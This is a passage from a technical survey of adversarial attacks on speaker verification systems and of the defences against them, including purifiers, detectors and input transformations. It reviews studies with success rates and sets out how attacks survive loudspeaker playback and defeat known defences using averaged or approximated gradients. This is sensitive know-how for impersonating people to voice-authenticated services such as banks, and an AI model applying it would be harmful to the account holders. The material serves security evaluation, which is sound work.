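Including the room in the optimisation raised the success rate from almost zero to 90%. But the test placements were in the same simulated room as the training placements, so the result doesn't show that the perturbation would work in a different room. Xie and colleagues also did not play anything through a real loudspeaker.

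Their simulation also passes the speech and the perturbation through the same room response, as though both came from one loudspeaker. The intended attack uses a hidden loudspeaker near a person speaking, so the microphone would record r₁ ∗ x + r₂ ∗ δ, with a different response for each source.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that an earlier attack that accounted for the room response succeeded in 98% of digital simulations but only 50% of cases when the researchers played the recordings in a physical test.

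### A perturbation beside a live speaker

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*, tested a universal perturbation physically. They designed the attack for services, such as banking apps, that ask the user to read out a random text. Such a service may check that the voice is the user's, that the words are correct, and that the sound isn't a replayed recording. The attacker therefore speaks the words live while a loudspeaker plays the perturbation.

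The perturbation must fool the speaker check without garbling the words. Zhang and colleagues first computed a universal perturbation from 15 recordings of the attacker's voice, using a method similar to that of Xie's group. They then continued the optimisation with a penalty on the perturbation's average strength across frequencies, which made it quieter. The attack required full access to the speaker network, a ResNet with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.36%, but no knowledge of the other two checks.

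For the physical test, the researchers measured the response of a real meeting room. A laptop beside the attacker played the perturbation, and the microphone stood 1.7 metres away. The table gives results for two men who took turns impersonating each other, using 15 sentences that were not in the training set. The word error rate measures how badly Google's speech recogniser transcribed the sentences.

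| Sound from the laptop | Attack success | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.4% |
| Random noise with the same peak | 0% | 17.8% |
| Universal perturbation, first step only | 80% | 21.8% |
| Universal perturbation, both steps | 100% | 15.0% |

The result shows that a universal perturbation can work in a real room without exact timing. It is weak evidence of how often such a perturbation would work for other people, because the physical experiment involved only three volunteers. The attackers had also measured the room in advance.

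### Surviving playback or staying unheard

A perturbation has to be strong enough to survive echo and noise, which usually makes it easier to hear. In the 2019 listening study by Chen and colleagues, the quiet recordings, in which few listeners heard noise, had all stopped fooling the system after playback. The recordings that still worked were the loud ones, which most listeners found noisy. When listeners compared these louder recordings with clean ones from the same person, 54.0% thought the speakers were different, against 42.2% for two unaltered recordings.

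Psychoacoustic hiding is meant to make a strong perturbation inaudible by placing it at frequencies where the speech will mask it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) applied this to attacks on transcription, and *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Wang, Guo and Xie, 2020) adapted it to attack an x-vector network.

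The method splits the speech into short windows and finds the strongest peaks in each window's spectrum. Each peak hides sounds around it up to a level that falls with distance in frequency. For a peak at 1,000 Hz, the formula puts the limit at that same frequency about 8 dB below the peak. A 70 dB component of the voice would thus hide a perturbation of up to about 62 dB. Combining the limits of all the peaks with the quietest sound people can hear gives a masking threshold T(k) for every frequency k. If P(k) is the level of the perturbation, the attacker minimises

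f(x + δ) + α · average over k of max{P(k) - T(k), 0}.

The second term is zero when the perturbation stays below the threshold everywhere. The constant α sets how much audibility matters compared with the attack's success.

Wang and colleagues started with perturbations that had an ordinary limit on each sample and succeeded in 71% to 74% of attacks. Continuing with the masking term raised the success rate to between 94% and 98.5%, probably in part because the new objective no longer had that limit. The resulting perturbations had slightly more energy, but listeners found them less noticeable. Thirty people compared 20 pairs of altered recordings, judging the masked version closer to the original in 68.7% of their answers and the other version closer in 11.3%.

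The researchers did not play these recordings over the air, where the perturbations might not stay hidden. Echoes would carry parts of a perturbation into pauses, where no speech covers it. Background noise could also drown out components that the attacker had kept faint. A universal perturbation is harder to hide because the masking threshold depends on the speech, which the attacker doesn't know in advance.

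### DUAP: speech and speaker recognition together

*DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computes one universal perturbation against both speech recognition and speaker recognition. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first pushes the transcript towards a chosen text, the second pushes the voice towards a chosen speaker, and the third penalises any part of the perturbation above the masking threshold. For the speaker loss, *DUAP* attacks ECAPA-TDNN, WavLM and a ResNet at once and rescales each network's loss, much as QFA2SR does.

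The attackers tested the perturbation on 800 utterances by 80 people, with 81 speakers enrolled. All three networks identified every utterance as the target speaker's. So did two systems not used in the optimisation, an x-vector system and HuBERT, another self-supervised model. An i-vector system, also not used in the optimisation, did so for 99.9% of utterances. The perturbation also garbled at least half of the characters in the transcript for 84% of utterances on Tencent's and Alibaba's commercial services and 60% on iFlytek's.

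The perturbations behind these success rates were extremely loud. The average signal-to-noise ratio was -7 dB, so the perturbation had five times the power of the speech. The recordings scored 1.63 on an automatic estimate of sound quality that runs from 1 to 5. The masking term hardly helped. Removing it changed the ratio from -6.96 to -7.04 dB and the quality score from 1.63 to 1.625. Giving the term more weight improved the sound but sharply reduced the effect on transcription.

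With noise this loud, the networks may mostly be identifying a "voice" in the perturbation. The 99.9% is therefore weak evidence of how the i-vector system responds to small changes. Most of the noise was there to disrupt the transcript. When Sun and colleagues left out the transcription loss, the ratio rose to 3.3 dB, and 82.1% of the attacks on speaker recognition still succeeded.

Sun and colleagues argue that an attack on a voice assistant has to defeat both parts of the system. But garbling the transcript would help someone who wants to block commands more than it would help an impostor, because a device that misunderstands the words will not carry out the command. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to leave the words intact. All the tests of DUAP used digital files, and the speaker test was closed-set, so the system could not reject the noisy recordings as matching none of the enrolled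 speakers.

### Attacks on recent networks after playback

The largest set of played attacks comes from *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, published in September 2025. Its dataset, AdvSV 2.0, contains 629,735 adversarial recordings totaling about 800 hours, made from the speech of 5,669 people. The researchers used PGD with a budget of 0.01 on four neural verification networks. They played most of the resulting recordings through three loudspeakers, costing 50 to 300 dollars, and re-recorded them with three phones. The loudspeaker and phone were 30 cm apart in a soundproof studio.

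White-box attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, an x-vector network and a ResNet succeeded every time when the networks received the audio as files, and they still worked after playback. Against the fourth network, RawNet3, playback reduced the success rate from 100% to 33.5%. The researchers attribute this drop to the features RawNet3 learns from the waveform, which playback distorts more than it distorts features modelled on human hearing.

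They then trained a neural network to simulate playback on each combination of devices. The attack starts from a simulated version of the played recording and continues until the altered recording also succeeds in simulated playback. The table shows average success rates for two of the targets.

| Target | Attack computed on | As a file | Played | Played, using the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
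| ECAPA-TDNN | ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | The other three networks | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| RawNet3 | RawNet3 | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| RawNet3 | The other three networks | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |

After playback, perturbations computed on the other three networks fooled RawNet3 far more often than those computed on RawNet3 itself. The stopping rule may explain this. The basic attack stopped as soon as the file's score crossed the acceptance threshold, so a small distortion could push the score back across it. An attack on three networks had to continue until it fooled all three, which probably gave it a larger margin. Some of the simulator's benefit may also come from a stricter stopping rule.

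### A detector for played attacks

The same researchers built a detector called CODA-OCC, which is trained only on genuine recordings, so it does not depend on examples of known attacks. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 turns each recording into features, and training fits a small sphere around the features of genuine speech. The detector flags any recording whose features fall outside the sphere. The full version fits separate spheres to different layers of the model and aligns two collections of genuine speech, audiobooks and online videos, so that it doesn't flag a change in recording conditions as an attack.

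The detector had an EER of 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an earlier method that resynthesises the recording and checks whether its speaker score changes. The new detector missed 11.2% of the adversarial recordings and wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine recordings from audiobooks and 19.9% of those from online videos. If one call in 1,000 were an attack and the overall false alarm rate of 11.3% applied, it would flag about 113 genuine callers for each attack.

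About 93% of the adversarial recordings in AdvSV 2.0 had been played through a loudspeaker, while the genuine recordings had not. The detector may therefore have recognised signs of playback as well as signs of the perturbation. Playing genuine recordings through the same devices would separate the two effects. The researchers also did not test an adaptive attack designed to evade the detector.

### Liveness detection and real conditions

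A genuine user normally speaks live, so signs of playback can reveal an attack. Liveness detection checks whether the sound comes from a person in front of the microphone. It may look for traces of a loudspeaker or of a second recording, or ask the user to say a random phrase. These checks don't depend on how the attacker computed the perturbation.

Requiring the speaker to say a random phrase stops an attacker who has only a recording of another sentence, but it does not stop a universal perturbation played while someone speaks. Zhang and colleagues also tested a detector that had won the replay category of ASVspoof 2019, a competition in detecting fake and replayed speech. It accepted 37.7% of 45 adversarial recordings from earlier studies, and 67.7% of 120 recordings in which a person spoke while a laptop played the perturbation. They do not report how many live recordings without a perturbation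 it accepted, so it is unclear how often it would reject real users.

A device with several microphones could also check whether all the sound comes from the same direction. This should make a separate loudspeaker easier to detect, though an attacker could hold the loudspeaker close to their mouth.

Short distances are realistic for some attacks. Someone with a stolen phone can place a loudspeaker 30 cm away in a quiet room, and has no reason to care whether the noise is audible. Attacking a smart speaker from across a living room is harder, as FAKEBOB's results at four metres suggest. Most of the high success rates come from attackers who had access to the model, its scores or measurements of the room. Azure was the only commercial service in these playback tests.

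An attacker calling a bank may not need a loudspeaker, because software can feed the altered audio directly into the call. This avoids the room's echoes and leaves no traces of a loudspeaker for a liveness check to find. The telephone network still compresses the sound, and none of these playback experiments measured how well a perturbation works after that compression.

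## Cleaning or screening the recording before it is scored

Processing each recording before the speaker model scores it takes less computation than adversarial training, which changes the model, or certified smoothing, which repeats each decision thousands of times. The system can apply a fixed transformation, such as adding noise or compressing the sound. It can also use purification, in which a trained model tries to rebuild the recording without the perturbation, or detection, in which the system rejects recordings that appear to have been altered. None of these methods requires retraining the speaker model, so an organisation that depends on i-vector PLDA could use any of them, although most tests of purifiers and detectors used neural speaker models.

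### Fixed transformations on an i-vector system

Chen and colleagues tested 22 transformations on the i-vector PLDA system from their 2022 comparison. Seven alter the waveform by adding noise, rounding, smoothing, resampling or filtering. Another seven are lossy codecs, which compress and decompress the sound, and the last eight compress the acoustic features. The table shows the system's accuracy with some of these transformations. The attacker computed each perturbation on the undefended system, without knowing about the transformation.

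| Transformation | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 77.8% | 81.2% | 89.1% | 78.5% |
| Quantisation | 86.8% | 61.2% | 67.2% | 86.8% | 49.9% |
| Median smoothing | 83.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 77.1% | 26.9% |
| Opus codec | 88.6% | 17.4% | 23.3% | 84.0% | 31.5% |
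| Feature compression | 94.0% | 16.3% | 20.8% | 91.4% | 42.0% |
| AMR codec | 96.8% | 6.4% | 15.9% | 94.8% | 24.6% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 0% | 0% | 84.6% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 87.4% | 0% |

Adding noise protects best, but it makes the system misidentify about one ordinary recording in nine, compared with one in 500 without it. The noise is only 16 dB below the speech and has about 30 times the power of a typical PGD perturbation. The perturbation stays in the recording, but the noise probably reduces its effect by filling the quiet frequency bands, where even a faint perturbation can change the logarithmic features a lot. If the noise in a band has 30 times the power of the original sound, a perturbation as strong as that sound raises the logarithm of the power by only about 0.09, instead of 1.39 without the noise.

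Quantisation rounds each 16-bit sample to a multiple of 512. PGD moves a sample by at most 66, so about 87% of samples round to the same value with or without the perturbation. The other 13% change by 512, so the average change is still 66. Rounding therefore makes the perturbation noisier but does not remove it, except in near-silence, where every sample rounds to zero.

The low-pass filter removes frequencies above about 4,000 Hz, on the assumption that perturbations lie at higher frequencies than speech. PGD does not confine the perturbation to those frequencies, and the part below the cutoff is enough to fool the system every time.

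Nearly all the transformations work against the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance pushes them back across it. With κ = 50, the filter and the variable-rate MP3 codec give no protection. Every transformation works better against FGSM than against PGD, even though FGSM adds more noise, because FGSM's examples lie closer to the boundary. Chen and colleagues chose each transformation's settings by its results on clean speech and against FGSM, the weakest attack, so other settings might do better against PGD.

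At the lowest bit rate tested, AMR, a codec designed for mobile calls, left the system with 6.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Such compression alone would therefore not stop an attack made by phone, though a real call adds other distortions.

### How an attacker adapts to the transformation

An attacker who knows about a transformation g can minimise f(g(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ). This is easy for filters and smoothing, which are deterministic and have exact gradients. Added noise is random and quantisation has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues used a standard technique from image recognition for each.

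Added noise is different every time, so a perturbation that works with one draw of noise may fail with the next. The attacker therefore averages the loss over R independent draws:

minimise over δ (1/R) · Σᵣ f(gᵣ(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

Averaging the gradient over R random draws of the transformation is called expectation over transformation. Averaging shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of √R, or about sevenfold for 50 draws, and keeps the part common to all draws. Over-the-air attackers do the same when they average over many simulated rooms.

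Quantisation has no useful gradient because its slope is zero almost everywhere. For example, samples at 700 and 701 both round to 512. With backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker applies the real rounding when computing the loss, but treats the rounding function as g(x) = x when computing the gradient. This is wrong for any single sample, but about right over thousands of samples because rounding preserves the average change.

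### What survives an adaptive attack

Most of the transformations failed once the attacker adapted. Attackers defeated filters and smoothing by using exact gradients, and quantisation by using BPDA. In the white-box setting, they defeated added noise and feature compression by averaging over draws or using a larger κ. Both defences still worked against the score-based attacks FAKEBOB and SirenAttack, because their randomness disrupts the attacker's estimates. QFA2SR's random changes had the same effect when combined with FAKEBOB.

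BPDA broke the codecs with a variable bit rate but not those with a constant bit rate, even though the same approximation had defeated all seven of the transformation defences that earlier researchers tried it on in image recognition. Chen and colleagues found that the output of constant-rate codecs is much further from the input, partly because the two no longer line up in time, so assuming that g(x) = x gives a misleading gradient.

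This is weak evidence that constant-rate codecs are secure. A better approximation might break them, and Chen and colleagues suggest aligning the two signals in time first. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size, already succeeded often by adding more noise. Against constant-rate AAC, its average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 53.0 to 32.7 dB, or about 100 times as much noise power, but this noise is still as quiet as the PGD perturbations that few listeners notice. Two of these codecs were also weaker against score-based attackers who knew about them. Adaptive FAKEBOB cut accuracy by 53.3 percentage points with constant-rate AAC and by 16.9 points with constant-rate MP3.

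For an existing i-vector system, a fixed transformation is an easy way to stop attackers who don't know about it, and a random one makes score-based attacks harder. None of the 22 transformations reliably protects against an attacker who has the model and knows the defence.

### Compressing the features by clustering

The eight feature transformations are versions of one method, which Chen and colleagues designed and named feature compression, or FeCo. It treats each frame's features as a point in space and proceeds in three steps:

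1. It sets the number of clusters to a fixed share of the number of frames. With a share of 0.2, a recording with 430 frames gets 86 clusters.
2. It runs k-means, a standard algorithm that starts from randomly chosen frames as cluster centres and then alternates between assigning each frame to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its frames.
3. It replaces the frames of each cluster with their mean, so the speaker model receives 86 frames instead of 430.

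Averaging cancels changes that differ from frame to frame. If an attack raises a feature by 0.1 in three frames of a cluster and lowers it by 0.1 in the other two, the mean moves by only 0.02. A change of 0.1 in the same direction in all five frames moves the mean by the full 0.1. The clusters also vary slightly from run to run because their starting centres are random, so the attacker doesn't know exactly which frames the system will average together.

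Feature compression alone did much worse than added noise against PGD on the i-vector system. It did far better when combined with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues built each of several transformations into AudioNet and trained the result on PGD examples. For the random transformations, they averaged each training gradient over ten draws, so each update took about nine times as many passes through the network as plain adversarial training. The attacks in the next table were adaptive and used 50 draws for the random transformations.

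| Defence | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 95.7% | 58.2% | 53.8% | 85.6% | 0.03% |
| With median smoothing | 92.8% | 49.8% | 44.1% | 76.4% | 0.2% |
| With downsampling | 95.3% | 51.4% | 44.1% | 79.9% | 0.7% |
| With quantisation | 95.7% | 72.1% | 64.1% | 79.8% | 0.3% |
| With added noise | 95.6% | 61.1% | 59.2% | 94.7% | 39.8% |
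| With feature compression | 97.8% | 93.7% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 39.9% |

Combining two defences doesn't always help. Adding smoothing or downsampling to adversarial training made it less effective, while adding feature compression improved every result, including accuracy on clean speech. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the random clustering used in feature compression, which gives the network more varied training examples.

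Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 60.6% when they tuned the attack on 1,000 of the test recordings, using 275 draws, 100 steps and a smaller step size. Accuracy had kept falling as they averaged over more draws, levelling off only at about 275, compared with 50 for added noise. A similarly tuned attack on the network with adversarial training alone left 47.0%. Feature compression therefore still improves accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, but this is less than the 31.7 points in the main test, where more than half of the improvement came from the attack averaging over too few draws.

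The tuned attack evaluates the model 275 × 100 = 27,500 times for each recording, instead of 100. A white-box attacker runs these evaluations on their own computer, and QFA2SR already takes thousands for one recording, so the increase matters less than it seems. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 25 also succeeded nearly every time, but it added noise loud enough for most people to hear (signal-to-noise ratio 15.6 dB, PESQ score 1.4).

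Nobody has shown that combining feature compression with adversarial training would work for i-vector PLDA. The i-vector system in these experiments used feature compression without adversarial training, and the adaptive attack succeeded.

### Rebuilding the recording with a generative model

A generative model learns what ordinary speech looks like and can produce more of it. The idea behind purification is that a perturbed recording lies slightly outside the range of ordinary speech, so a model that can only produce ordinary speech will leave the perturbation out when it rebuilds the recording. Joshi and colleagues compared three such models in 2021:

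- Defense-GAN searches for the input to a generator network whose output best matches the spectrogram of the recording, and passes on that output. The result was too smooth for good speaker recognition, so the researchers mixed it equally with the original.
- A variational autoencoder squeezes the spectrogram through a much smaller set of numbers and expands it again, in the hope that small perturbations won't fit through.
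- A vocoder called Parallel WaveGAN computes a new waveform from the recording's mel-spectrogram, which describes the energy in each frequency band over time but not the exact shape of the wave.

They also tested randomised smoothing, but with only one draw of noise per decision, so it gave no certificate and amounted to adding noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about 9 dB louder than speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.07. They had fine-tuned the speaker network on this kind of noise, so it could still recognise speakers. An unmodified i-vector system would probably fail with this much noise.

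The task was to identify which of 40 known speakers was talking in each of 1,283 recordings. All the attacks took the defence into account. Some used BPDA, computing the gradient as if the purifier left the sound unchanged, and others computed the exact gradient through the purifier. The table gives accuracy at three perturbation budgets under an iterative attack equivalent to PGD without a random start, and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

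| Defence | Gradient | No attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Noise | exact | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 18.9% | 96.9% |
| Defense-GAN | approximate | 96.3% | 23.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 60.9% |
| Autoencoder | approximate | 98.9% | 67.2% | 12.7% | 0.9% | 56.1% |
| Autoencoder | exact | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% |
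| Vocoder | approximate | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder | exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Noise, then vocoder | approximate | 95.6% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Noise, then vocoder | exact | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 14.4% | 92.8% |

At ε = 0.01, accuracy with the vocoder is 99.5% when the attacker approximates the vocoder's gradient, but only 0.8% when the attacker computes it exactly. The constant-rate codecs that withstood BPDA in the other study could be similarly vulnerable.

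The paper's summary reports, as its main result, an average accuracy of 93% for noise followed by the vocoder, compared with 52% without a defence. Both figures average over twelve attack settings, including single-step attacks and a transferred universal perturbation that the undefended network mostly withstood. The 93% is for attacks that use approximate gradients, and the average falls to about 76% with exact gradients.

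Even the exact-gradient figures may be too high. Chen and colleagues object that these attacks did not deal properly with the random noise, and so gave a false sense of robustness. As Joshi and colleagues describe them, the attacks do not average over several draws of the noise at each step. Noise provides most of the protection in the last two rows and the row for noise alone, so the objection applies to the defences that did best. The study's own results give it some support. When the researchers ran the attack for 50 or 100 steps, accuracy with noise and the vocoder fell to between 70% and 78% at budgets of 0.001 and 0.01, even with approximate gradients. Each step uses fresh noise, so a longer attack averages over the noise to some extent, even though it was not designed to.

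The defences did much worse in speaker verification. Joshi and colleagues tested them against attacks that used exact gradients, on five-second recordings of people who were not in the training data. The vocoder raised the equal error rate (EER) on clean speech from 2.2% to 3.1%, and under the iterative attack at ε = 0.001 the EER was 50%, the same as without a defence. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the EER under attack to 27.9%, but raised it on clean speech to 21.3%, almost ten times the original and too high for a bank to use. Recognising one of 40 familiar voices through loud noise is evidently much easier than verifying an unfamiliar one.

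### Self-supervised and diffusion purifiers

Later purifiers use stronger models of speech. A self-supervised model can reconstruct a recording from its own context, which tends to remove details that the context doesn't support. Wu and colleagues used such models in 2021 for both purification and detection. Bai and colleagues mention this work but left it out of their 2026 comparison, so their adaptive tests don't cover it.

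That comparison concentrates on diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to generate sound by reversing a gradual process of adding noise. After t steps of that process, a recording x becomes

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 - aₜ) · n,

where n is Gaussian noise and aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. The model learns to predict n from xₜ and subtract it. To purify a recording, the system adds a little noise, enough to drown the perturbation, and then has the model remove the noise.

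Bai and colleagues tested how much the added noise and the denoising model each contribute to the purifier AudioPure, using the ECAPA-TDNN network and a 50-step attack similar to PGD. Without a defence, the attack raised the EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. With one step of noise and the denoising model, the EER under attack was 3.85%. With the noise alone, it was 4.05%, at about a tenth of the computing time. Almost all the protection therefore came from the noise. Results for another diffusion purifier, DAP, support this conclusion. DAP denoises the recording without adding noise first, and the EER under the same attack was 28.15%.

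### Learning which noise to add

If noise provides most of the protection, choosing it carefully might improve the defense. This is the idea behind the positive-incentive noise predictor (PnP), which Bai and colleagues introduced in July 2026. A small network predicts a noise pattern from the recording. PnP combines this pattern with random noise in roughly equal proportions and mixes the result into the recording.

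To train the predictor, the researchers computed adversarial versions of the training recordings against ECAPA-TDNN and kept the speaker network fixed. If S measures the similarity of two recordings' embeddings, x is a clean recording, and p(x) and p(x′) are the outputs for it and its adversarial version x′, the main loss is

max{0, 0.9 - S(x, p(x))} + max{0, 0.9 - S(x, p(x′))}.

The first term keeps the voice recognisable after processing, and the second moves the processed attack closer to the original speaker. Each term has no further effect once the similarity reaches 0.9. The main version, PnP-Diff, mixes in the noise in the same proportions as the first step of a diffusion model. A simpler version, PnP-Gaussian, adds the noise to the recording.

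The next table gives ECAPA-TDNN's EER under the 50-step attack. The adaptive attacker knows the purifier and computes gradients through it. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Defence | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | does not apply |
| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | not reported |
| DAC, a neural codec | 1.70% | 18.85% | not reported |
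| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 2.35% | 5.45% | 20.60% |

Against a non-adaptive attacker, who does not account for the defence, PnP-Diff protects about as well as adding random noise and disturbs ordinary recordings less. It is also fast, taking 0.014 seconds per second of speech. The predictor trained on ECAPA-TDNN also protected three other networks. Under non-adaptive attack, their EERs were 2.90% for CAM++ and 0.70% for each of the two ResNet variants. The same predictor might therefore work in front of an i-vector system, or engineers could train one for that system because the i-vector calculation is differentiable, though neither approach has been reported.

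The adaptive results are harder to interpret. AudioPure adds about as much noise as the random-noise defence, and its denoiser made almost no difference in the earlier test. Yet the adaptive attack raised the EER to 41.60% with random noise and only to 10.40% with AudioPure. Denoising may help against an attacker who adapts, or it may only make the gradient harder to follow, as the clustering in feature compression did until the attacker averaged over 275 draws. Bai and colleagues describe an attacker with full knowledge of the purifier, but not one who averages over several draws at each step, and all the adaptive results come from one attack at one length. A well-informed attacker can therefore raise the EER to about 10%, and a stronger attack may raise it further.

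The result for random noise is odd in another way. The adaptive recordings that fooled the system with noise had almost no effect when the researchers removed the noise, and the EER was only 2.40%. One would expect a perturbation that works despite random noise to work without it too. The attack may have exploited the particular noise that the system later added, which a real attacker could not know in advance. If so, 41.60% overstates the danger. The paper does not discuss this.

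### Detecting altered recordings

A detector only has to flag a suspicious recording, without recovering the speaker's identity. The system can then prompt the caller to try again or use another form of identification.

The simplest approach is to train a classifier on clean and adversarial recordings. Li and colleagues tried this in their 2020 follow-up to the i-vector attacks. Joshi and colleagues note that such a classifier fails on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

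*Pairing Weak with Strong* (2021), which Chen and colleagues discuss, instead runs twin speaker models on each recording and checks whether their results are consistent. A perturbation computed on one model often has less effect on another, so disagreement can indicate an attack. An organisation with an i-vector system could in principle pair it with a neural network, since quiet perturbations transferred poorly between the two in the 2019 experiments. But an attacker who knows about both models can attack them together, as QFA2SR does with four. Chen and colleagues say that neither the classifier nor the twin models had been tested against an adaptive attack, and that attackers might evade both by adding the detector to their loss.

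Most recent detectors use a purifier. They score the recording before and after processing and measure the change:

d = |S(x) - S(g(x))|.

Suppose an impostor's altered recording scores 0.7, and processing destroys the perturbation and lowers the score to 0.1. A genuine recording's score might fall only from 0.7 to 0.65. A threshold of 0.2 on the change in score, d, would separate the two. Engineers can set this threshold without examples of attacks, by choosing how many false alarms they will accept on clean recordings.

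*Neural Codec-Based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) uses a neural codec as g. The codec compresses speech into a short code and reconstructs it, which removes part of the perturbation. *MDD* (August 2025) introduced the mask diffusion detector. It hides small square patches covering a tenth of the recording's mel-spectrogram, adds noise, and has a diffusion model fill in the gaps and remove the noise. The model also receives a transcript from a speech recogniser to help it reconstruct what was said. A vocoder then turns the result into sound for the second score. The diffusion model learns only from genuine speech.

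A detector that masks parts of the spectrogram caught 96.9% of 1,000 adversarial recordings made with 50-step PGD against ECAPA-TDNN, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean recordings. The diffusion purifier DAP detected 71.7%, and three neural codecs detected between 45.4% and 65.8%. Masking contributed little, since the same detector without it caught 95.0%. Masking half of the spectrogram lowered detection to 76.3%.

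These comparisons make the older methods look worse than they are. *MDD* retrained them on the same small collection of speech as its own model, and the retrained versions badly damaged ordinary recordings. One codec, AcademiCodec, raised the EER on clean speech to 51.4%, which is no better than guessing. Bai and colleagues measured 5.35% with the publicly available version. With DAP, the EER on clean speech was 31.2% in *MDD* and 1.65% in Bai and colleagues' study.

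In the 2026 comparison, the methods detected nearly equal shares of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%: 94.1% for the mask diffusion detector (its developers' own figure), 94.6% for adding random noise, 96.0% for the public neural codec SpeechTokenizer, and 96.6% for PnP-Diff. Adding noise and scoring the recording again therefore detects attacks about as well as a diffusion model with a speech recogniser and a vocoder, and it needs almost no computing. The mask diffusion detector was much worse than noise at purifying recordings, leaving an EER of 18.0% under attack and raising the EER on clean speech from 1.4% to 4.0%.

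If one call in 1,000 were an attack, a 1% false alarm rate would still flag about ten genuine callers for each attack. The over-the-air detector would flag about ten times as many, though it had the harder task of classifying recordings after playback.

Neither study reports an attack designed to evade detection. Such an attack would have to raise the score both before and after processing, for example by minimising f(x + δ) + f(g(x + δ)), which is harder than fooling only the processed version. The adaptive recordings that fooled the system when random noise was added had almost no effect without the noise, so a detector that compares the two scores would probably have caught many of them. With PnP-Diff, the adaptive recordings raised the EER to 11.15% with the purifier and 14.60% without it, even though the attack targeted only the purified version. Some of these recordings may already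 fool the system with and without the purifier, and an attack that targeted both cases would presumably do better.

### Removing perturbations that protect the speaker

People can also use adversarial perturbations to protect their privacy. Someone who posts a recording online can add a perturbation that stops speaker recognition software from linking it to their other recordings, while listeners still hear the same voice. Anyone who wants to identify the speaker could use the methods in this section to try to remove the perturbation.

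*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether such perturbations can be removed completely, restoring the original recording. It considers removers with three levels of knowledge. An ignorant remover knows nothing about how the perturbation was made. A semi-informed remover has access to the method and can train on pairs of original and altered recordings. In the well-informed case, the network that makes the perturbations and the network that removes them are trained together.

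The researchers made the perturbations in two main ways. They used an iterative gradient attack on ECAPA-TDNN, which optimises a new perturbation for each recording, and a trained network that produces a perturbation in a single pass. The table shows results for male speakers. A higher EER means better protection. The signal-to-noise ratio compares each recording with the original, and the researchers counted anything above 50 dB as a full restoration.

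| Processing | Iterative attack: EER | Iterative attack: SNR | Trained network: EER | Trained network: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1.2% | no difference | 1.2% | no difference |
| Perturbed, no removal | 56.7% | 31.2 dB | 18.6% | 32.4 dB |
| Ignorant: ordinary denoiser | 56.6% | 31.3 dB | 18.1% | 32.4 dB |
| Ignorant: added noise | 13.0% | 23.9 dB | 4.9% | 24.1 dB |
| Semi-informed: trained denoiser | 30.7% | 35.1 dB | 1.3% | 40.0 dB |

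A denoiser trained on everyday noise did nothing, presumably because the perturbation doesn't resemble the noise it had learned to remove. Adding noise moved the recording further from the original but made the speaker much easier to recognise. Against the iterative attack, adding noise worked better than a denoiser trained on examples of that attack, although the denoiser's output was closer to the original. Evidently, a defence can make the speaker recognisable again without removing the perturbation, which is enough for someone who only wants to identify the speaker.

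The trained network's perturbations were much easier to remove. A semi-informed denoiser brought the EER back to 1.3%, almost the same as for the original recording. The trained network probably produces similar patterns each time, which another network can learn to recognise, whereas the iterative attack starts afresh for every recording. In the well-informed case, the two networks nearly eliminated the perturbation and restored the original. A speaker could perhaps use such a pair to publish a protected recording and give the remover only to people they trust.

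The protection was also weaker against a speaker recognition system other than the one used to make the perturbation. The iterative attack raised that system's EER for male speakers from 1.2% to only 18.0%, and adding noise then lowered it to 5.9%.

The perturbations in the first two cases were not designed to survive removal, so adaptive ones might protect speakers better. But a speaker who publishes a recording is in a worse position than someone attacking a bank, who can study the bank's defence before choosing a perturbation. The speaker has to choose one before knowing how others will try to remove it, and anyone with a copy of the recording can keep trying new methods.

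## How voice cloning and other attacks on voice biometrics differ

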